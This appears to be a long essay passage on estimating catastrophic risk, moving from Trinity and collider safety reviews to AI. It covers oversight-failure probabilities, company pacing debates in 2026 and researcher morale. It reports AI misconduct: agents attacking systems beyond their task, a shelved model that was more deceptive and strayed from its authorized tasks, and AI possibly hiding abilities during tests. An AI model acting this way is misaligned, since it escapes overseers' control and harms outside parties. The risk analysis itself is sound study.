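In each case, people who wanted the results judged the danger. Jack Sandweiss, one of the four RHIC reviewers, had led Brookhaven's earlier search for strangelets. This overlap is hard to avoid, because the physicists who understand strangelets best are usually the ones who want to look for them. Secrecy made the problem worse at Los Alamos. Ord notes that the ignition calculations received less outside review than an ordinary academic paper, and that a second team could have studied the ignition question separately.

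Timing also mattered. Teller raised the alarm in 1942, when the project was small and fairly easy to redirect. The reviews of RHIC and the LHC appeared when the machines were nearly ready, so a finding of danger would have meant abandoning years of work. Opponents of the LHC sued to stop it, but no court did so.

A clear finding that the air would burn would very probably have stopped the Trinity test, since the physicists and their families would have died too. But without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody at Brookhaven or CERN could have said whether a small risk, such as one in a million, was too high. These cases also can't show whether decision-makers would heed a high estimate, because no official study produced one. Scientists reported a negligible risk, and their institutions went ahead.

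Germany's wartime bomb project does not seem to be an exception. According to the Nautilus article, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish it in time to affect the war. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, did recall that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a star.

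### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a similar calculation for AI. It defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a May 2025 Guardian article, Tegmark urged companies building superintelligence to calculate this probability rigorously. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

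The method starts from scalable oversight, in which people or trusted AI systems supervise systems more capable than themselves. Tegmark's team treated this as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 out of 11 games. The team measured how performance in several games, including debates and a contest to hide flaws in computer code, improves with general ability. When the AI was 400 points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

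Oversight can also proceed in steps, with a trusted system checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Control holds only if every step works. If each of four steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them work is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the Compton constant is 19%. The danger also grows with repetition. A company that went through such a process every month, with a 1% chance of failure each time, would have a 70% chance of losing control within ten years.

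These numbers are much less trustworthy than the physicists' were. Konopinski's team knew the laws that govern hot gases and could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, so they extrapolate from games between much weaker systems. A system trying to escape might also hide its abilities during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a good theory nor a record of similar cases, and their objection applies here too. If a company calculated a Compton constant of 1%, the third row of the earlier table would be a more realistic guide to the danger, though the 20% and 10% in that row are also guesses.

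Still, a rough estimate is more useful for AI than it was for colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take seriously even a small chance of a large enough disaster, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment is about 17,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be far above the limit.

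Companies may have little to put into such a calculation yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production. Researchers have outlined how a company could argue that its controls would contain an untrustworthy AI, but nobody has demonstrated a complete argument like this for a powerful system. A company that did produce a figure would also need to have set a risk limit beforehand. Otherwise it could treat almost any figure as permission to proceed, and a low figure might encourage risk compensation.

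## What AI companies and governments did when estimates were high

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with developing AI although they thought the danger was serious, unlike the physicists behind the Trinity test and the particle colliders, who went ahead because they thought the danger from their experiments was negligible.

### Building what they feared

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By the end of the year he had founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. In an email to Musk that May, which came out years later in a lawsuit, Altman gave the replacement argument as a reason for doing so. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

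Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would have deprived people of its benefits, such as cures for disease, or left the technology to authoritarian governments. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success forces its rivals to compete on safety.

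That hope goes beyond the replacement argument because it assumes that joining the race will change how the others behave. Some evidence supports this assumption. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). But Anthropic also became one of the strongest competitors in the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model an extra team can lower everyone's safety. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

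### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its original policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. If a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause until they were.

In January 2026, Amodei warned of "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. On February 24, Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would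 set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

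Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries race theorists most. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is 33%.

Anthropic also blamed the state of the evidence. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were unlikely to help someone make weapons, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not say for certain when a model had crossed one. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were in a similar position when they did not know the threshold,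 and their cooperation collapsed.

Two further reasons were that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that no company could alone implement some of the safeguards planned for stronger models. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". None of these reasons was that the estimated danger had fallen.

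Anthropic claimed that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone worse. One reply is that a lone pause can still lower the risk, as it did in Gan's model. Another came from David Sacks, an investor and former chief AI adviser to President Donald Trump, after Anthropic and its rivals later called for a joint slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he told them to slow down by themselves if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a fair test of sincerity, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's claim about who would take the lead.

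Anthropic makes the same argument about countries. In two scenarios for 2028, it contends that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules, and that America should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of this view, lists the uses of AI that Amodei himself fears, including propaganda by governments and corporations, swarms of armed drones and a global dictatorship. An American lead would not by itself prevent an American government or company from using AI in these ways.

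### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

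In the statement, the signatories asked for the means to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not promise to stop work. They cited competitive pressure. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world was in a "deadly race" but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know that coordination may be needed and know that the others knew it too. Companies that would all prefer a joint pause may keep racing because they do not know that the others would prefer it too. A public list of names makes those preferences visible, though a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

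The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the main criticisms of the signatories: they wanted rules to shut out newer rivals, were showing off their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism has some force against Amodei, who runs a company, but very little against an engineer whose employer would hire a replacement.

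### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

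Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The next day he wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He and Coxon agreed that the danger was grave but disagreed about whether to keep working at the company, and Hubinger stayed.

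Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He attributes his change of mind to two recent developments and does not cite a new probability of catastrophe. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little harm, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

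Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's speed thus depended on a step it could not take alone. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

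According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, he also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If American companies are nine months ahead and China keeps its pace, they can delay by up to nine months. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, since the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. If each month of American delay slowed China by half a month, American companies could delay by 18 months before losing their lead.

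Rival chief executives responded within hours. Musk, who had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". He said AI would still progress rapidly, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks have significant costs. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

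### Washington's response

Trump rejected the warnings. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports, and called the idea of a robot takeover "a hoax". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he wanted above all to stay ahead of China.

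Although the president dismissed the larger risk from AI, his administration had already acted on a specific danger. In June it banned two of Anthropic's advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control laws because no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord. Each company would set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. According to the accord's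 text, the steps might later become law, but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology.

The signatories disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A week earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

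Members of Congress were more worried, or at least thought the issue could win them votes. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a compulsory pause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three later proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before any advanced model came out. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three had become law by December 4.

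### A shelved model and a proposed limit

The day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Altman told CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

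OpenAI slowed down only in some respects. On the day Altman said this, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked into other organizations' systems. A successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

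On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower scores are better.

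Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure was easy to game, missed much of what makes a model capable, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That kind of training rewards a model for good results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. By then the two companies were arguing about how to measure a limit, a more practical question than whether to have one, and had not yet agreed.

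### What changed in practice

Most of what happened in 2026 changed only what people said:

| Event | What it committed anyone to | Change in conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Less than before | None visible, since the case it prepares for had not arisen |
| Government ban on two models, June | Keeping them off the market | Yes, for a couple of weeks |
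| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | None |
| Chief executives' support for pacing, September | Nothing specific | None by itself |
| Promises to admit outside evaluators, September | Giving outsiders access to unreleased work | Yes |
| OpenAI's shelved model, September | Giving up a planned release | Yes, for one model |
| White House Accord, September | Audits and board committees, with no limit on speed | Little, since companies already did some of this |
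| Bills in Congress | Nothing until they pass | None |
| Proposed capability limits, November–December | Nothing yet | Anthropic published its perplexity figures |

Access for outside evaluators is the clearest case of a promise that companies kept. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations in November. Such access does not slow any company down, but it could help companies verify one another's restraint. Joint pacing requires this verification in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

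It is hard to tell whether these actions slowed AI progress, because nobody outside the companies knows what they would otherwise have trained. Amodei and Altman both said that progress would remain fast, so rapid progress in the autumn does not prove they broke their word.

### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Some critics think the companies' warnings are a way of selling AI. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilization would surely also be able to handle a customer's emails, and that companies seeking enormous investments need their products to seem very powerful. Serazio accepts that the warnings can be sincere and still serve this purpose. Quartz likewise wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

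The timing gives the critics some support. Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing in early June. That same month, it released a new model and Amodei published another essay on AI's dangers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he denied the industry merely had a public relations problem and called the public's concern justified. In September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weak evidence for either side, because American companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

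Other evidence does not fit the marketing theory well. Coxon gave up his career in the industry. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, which is an odd thing to tell customers. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing. Altman attributed the delay to the need to make safety decisions with confidence, although the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. A successful sales pitch should have raised stock prices, although they can move for many reasons over a few days.

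Sacks suspected two other commercial motives. Regulation might shut out newer competitors, and a slowdown would reduce the companies' liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The second motive would still be a reason for real caution, since fear of lawsuits is one way society makes companies consider harm. Trump thought it suspicious that industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, though others might take the request as a sign of sincerity.

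Lennard's main objection is that talk of extinction, whether or not the executives believe it, conveniently draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, just as opposition to data centers was growing. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less concerned about present harms, which is evidence against her claim as it applies to the public. The experiments do not show whether legislators with little time would neglect one problem for the other.

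Commercial motives probably shaped how and when the companies warned about AI risk, though a self-interested warning may still be accurate. Those motives do not explain why OpenAI would withhold a finished model, unless the publicity was worth more than the sales.

### Why the companies turned to pacing

A high estimate alone cannot explain why Amodei changed his mind that summer. In September 2025, a year before he called for pacing, he had already put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the intervening year. The estimate may still have been necessary for the change, because an executive who put the risk near zero would probably have treated the agents' attack as an ordinary security failure.

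By Amodei's own account, a delay would achieve more in 2026 than in 2023. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. By 2026, he thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could "greatly reduce the risk". In the earlier formula for when a precaution is worth taking, this raises the risk reduction, *p*₀ − *p*₁, even if *p*₀ stays the same. Faster progress added urgency, since waiting would leave less time for such research to help.

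The agents' attack probably mattered too. Amodei names it as one of his two reasons, and it gave him a concrete, dated example of the danger. But people often cite a dramatic event for a decision they were already close to making. In July he had signed the employees' statement, which mentions automated research but no incident.

Pressure from staff is harder to assess. Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay appeared, which suggests that the resignation affected the essay's timing. The July statement is weaker evidence of staff pressure, because so many of the companies' leaders signed it. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety requirements, and for slowing down when necessary, a few days before the essay. Politicians were pressing too. The midterm elections were less than two months away, polls showed broad support for caution, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting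 safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

The hope of coordination best explains why so many rivals agreed within a day. Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and others may have felt the same without wanting to go first. That hope explains less about Amodei's decision, since Musk's support came after the essay. It also fits the fact that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a limit on its own rate of progress that would hold even if its rivals ignored it.

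The actions that required sacrifice had narrower causes. OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its tests, and the government banned two models whose safeguards it distrusted. Both had evidence about specific models and the power to keep them off the market.

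## Resignation and continued effort among AI safety researchers

In Malawi, fatalism appeared only among people who thought infection was nearly certain. Some AI safety researchers have been almost as sure of catastrophe for years. Most of them have no power to withhold a model or negotiate a treaty, so if despair makes people stop trying, they are the most likely to stop.

### Dignity as a unit of measurement

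Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the first people to work on aligning AI with human goals. On April 1, 2022, he announced on the online forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He expected that if a researcher warned that an AI system might be planning to deceive people, managers would carry on because they could not be sure and their rivals were close behind. He thought that even if the more careful companies stopped, another would destroy the world about a year later.

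Yudkowsky worried that people who agreed with him would lose the will to work, since doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% still leaves it at about 0%. He suggested that they aim for dignity instead, and measure it by the log-odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the log-odds are

log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A project that doubles the odds adds one bit, or one unit of dignity, however bad the odds were before.

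| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

The gain in dignity is the same in all four rows, but the risk reduction is about 170 times as large in the third row as in the first. Dignity is therefore a poor guide to how much someone should sacrifice for the cause. It works well enough for choosing between two plans, because the plan that adds more bits also reduces the risk more.

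Small contributions can also add up to more than a pessimist working alone would expect. If the chance of survival started at 0.1%, ten projects that each doubled the odds (a gain of one bit) would raise it to 51%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last about 17 points. Yudkowsky considered this possibility but told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected only a handful of such projects and a lot more bad news.

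In his "Death With Dignity" post, Eliezer Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to stop working on AI risk. He asked whether dignity meant accepting death and no longer fighting, and answered "Don't be ridiculous", because that would not improve the odds of survival. A colleague added, with his approval, that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that its staff did not all share his view. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had given probabilities of disaster ranging from 66% to 98%.

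Many readers took the post as a surrender anyway. People usually associate "dying with dignity" with terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and the April Fools' date left some unsure how much of the post Yudkowsky meant. He also showed a mild form of rational fatalism, admitting that he was now trying a little less hard. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50% and effort could raise it most.

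### Hope and desperate plans

Much of the post warns against desperate gambles. Someone who thinks everyone will die anyway may decide to assume that an unlikely scheme will work, or may feel free to lie or steal for it. Yudkowsky argued that people rarely make only one such assumption. After three assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also thought that lying would destroy the trust people need to work together.

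The difference between a 95% and a 100% risk of catastrophe matters even for pessimists, because anyone who rounds a small chance of survival down to zero will see no downside to a reckless gamble. Suppose careful work has a 5% chance of saving humanity, while a reckless scheme has a 2% chance and would ruin the careful work. The scheme lowers the chance of survival from 5% to 2%, but a person who believes "we're dead anyway" thinks it raises the chance from zero to 2%.

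Readers reacted to the post in opposite ways. One said that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds. The post brought another to tears. A third said that realizing nobody had a workable plan had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes a motivation problem in which people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever is most likely to work. They might lie in bed depressed, or take a well-paid technology job and spend the money on pleasure. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or talk themselves into thinking success is likely, which distorts their judgment. Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal to one they could reach.

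The best-known alternative is Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game. A good player identifies them and prepares for them without pretending they are likely. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a less depressing name. Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail.

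Critics replied that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas a card player knows which cards are left in the deck. People who assume that the few outs they have thought of are the only ones may damage outs they never noticed. A hundred people who each play to a different out may also get in one another's way. One commenter added that doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment. If a destructive plan does 50 times as much harm as a good plan does good, a slogan has to inspire more than 50 good plans for every destructive one to do more good than harm.

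Ladish accepted that this was a risk but thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem. Neither side had more than anecdotes about how the slogans affected people. Both agreed that researchers should keep an accurate view of the odds, but they disagreed about which words would help people bear it.

### From research to campaigning

One critic complained that it made no sense for MIRI to lose all hope without seriously trying to get a moratorium on AI development. MIRI later did try to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Duleba (2024) set out this objective in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* and explained that MIRI now put policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment work.

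In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arc magazine reports that Yudkowsky put the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares "above 95 percent", and that both called for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Soares compared the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the sensible response is to shout at the driver to stop. They still thought people might one day build a benevolent superintelligence, but not soon.

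*The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) describes this outlook as closer and closer to "a sort of fatalism". Soares had said there was no time left to develop adequate technical safeguards, and that only raising the alarm remained. MIRI's leaders had become fatalistic about alignment research, but they moved their effort to raising the alarm, which they thought might still help prevent a catastrophe. They resemble the antinuclear activists of 1983, who also rated disaster more likely than other people did and believed that citizens could help prevent it.

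MIRI's history shows that people who are nearly certain of doom can still be activists, but not how often they are. Suppose that 100 researchers conclude that doom is almost certain, and 80 of them quietly take up other work while 20 campaign. Outsiders would hear only from the 20 and might conclude that despair makes people active. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unusual because they had built their careers around the problem and ran an organization with staff and donors, which made it much harder for them to do nothing than it would be for someone with the same estimate and an unrelated job.

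### Burnout, pensions and families

The best figures on morale come from a survey that the researcher Spencer Greenberg discussed in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* summarizes the results. Of respondents, 59% reported burnout, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. The most common complaint, at 68%, was difficulty switching off from work, which suggests that overwork was more widespread than giving up.

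The survey covered only 80 people, some of whom worked on other causes, such as animal welfare. Even with a random sample of that size, the 29% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This sample was not random. People under strain may have been more eager to answer, but anyone who had already quit in despair would probably not have taken part.

The strain may also come mainly from working conditions rather than fear of extinction. One reader compared the figures with surveys of early-career academics, in which about a quarter had symptoms of depression and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many AI safety researchers move between short fellowships and grants much as academics do. By one estimate, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, while organizers of training programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 research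 fellowship places in 2026. The survey could help separate the two explanations if it showed whether people with higher estimates of catastrophe felt more hopeless than colleagues in similar jobs.

Personal accounts show that people can be distressed and still make an effort. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person says they now expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner than before, and compares this to receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counseling and took antidepressants, but also moved their career to AI and now donate only to efforts to reduce existential risks. They still save for retirement, but spend more freely and throw more parties.

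Others have stopped saving for retirement. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares is one of them and quotes his explanation: "I just don't expect the world to be around." But Soares continues to campaign, so a lack of retirement saving is weak evidence that someone has given up on prevention. It may not even indicate pessimism. Denkenberger's *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (2025) suggests that people estimate the chance that AI will *not* have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that share of the normal amount. Someone who puts that chance at 30% would save 30% as much as usual, even if they expected the transformation to go well and make everyone rich.

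Time and donations are better evidence of whether someone has given up. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people who think stopping AI is humanity's only hope should devote much of their time and money to it. It says many prominent pessimists do, but acknowledges that prominent pessimists may not be typical.

There is less evidence about families, and hardly any about what people choose to study. One forum contributor spends two-thirds of his time in San Francisco for work while his wife and child live in Boston. If he still thought advanced AI was 30 years away, he would probably settle in Boston even if he got less done. His belief that the danger is near has led him to work more and spend less time with them.

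### The mood inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

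The anonymous employees who spoke to a reporter are anxious and angry, but those who want training to stop have not resigned themselves to disaster. Employees who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than those who don't, and employees who have quietly stopped caring have no reason to talk to one.

Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to fatalism. In Time, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the race was happening, gave up on stopping it, and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. This attitude can sustain itself, because each employee who stays silent makes speaking up look more pointless to the others. The employees' joint statement in July may have weakened this attitude, though Coxon's remarks came two months later.

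### Leaving in protest

Many AI safety researchers who resign continue the same work elsewhere, even though resigning can look like giving up. Joe Benton, for example, thought that humanity might not survive the arrival of superintelligence and that competition led every leading company to spend too little on safety. He left Anthropic in August to join the outside evaluator METR (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

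In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because those efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says that for years he dismissed warnings about AI because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless, and he asks employees to consider whether they are doing the same. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse.

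Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had become more optimistic because he saw a possible technical solution, an AI with no goals of its own that would only make honest predictions and could help supervise other systems. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing this AI, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. Bengio says the work now lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to move, while they have a financial interest in staying.

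The main argument for staying, which Bengio acknowledges, is that insiders have far more information and resources. Paul Christiano made a similar choice in September, when he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his warning that without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Christiano and Bengio both consider the danger grave but disagree about where a worried person can do the most to reduce it.

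Whether a safety researcher should resign depends partly on who would replace them. If a researcher lowers the risk by 10 units inside a company, a replacement would lower it by 8, and the researcher could lower it by 3 from outside, then leaving lowers the risk by one more unit than staying. But if so many safety researchers left that the company could find only replacements who lowered it by 4, each departure would raise the risk by 3 units. Bengio's advice could therefore be right for one researcher but wrong for a whole safety team, unless the departures forced the company to slow down. If he is right that safety work sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model, researchers may also achieve less inside a company than in this example, which would strengthen the case for leaving.

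## Forecasts of risk under different policies

A researcher deciding whether to quit an AI company needs to compare the risk if they leave with the risk if they stay. A government considering a pause needs the same kind of comparison, and P(doom) does not provide it. A conditional forecast comes closer, because it gives the probability of catastrophe if a named policy or event happens.

### What P(doom) averages over

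Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of effort to keep AI from taking over. Plan A has the most institutional support. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited computing power, and under Plan E hardly anyone does. A table posted by Charbel Raphael combines the risk under each plan with the chance that the world follows it:

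| Plan | Chance the world follows it | Risk of takeover if it does | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

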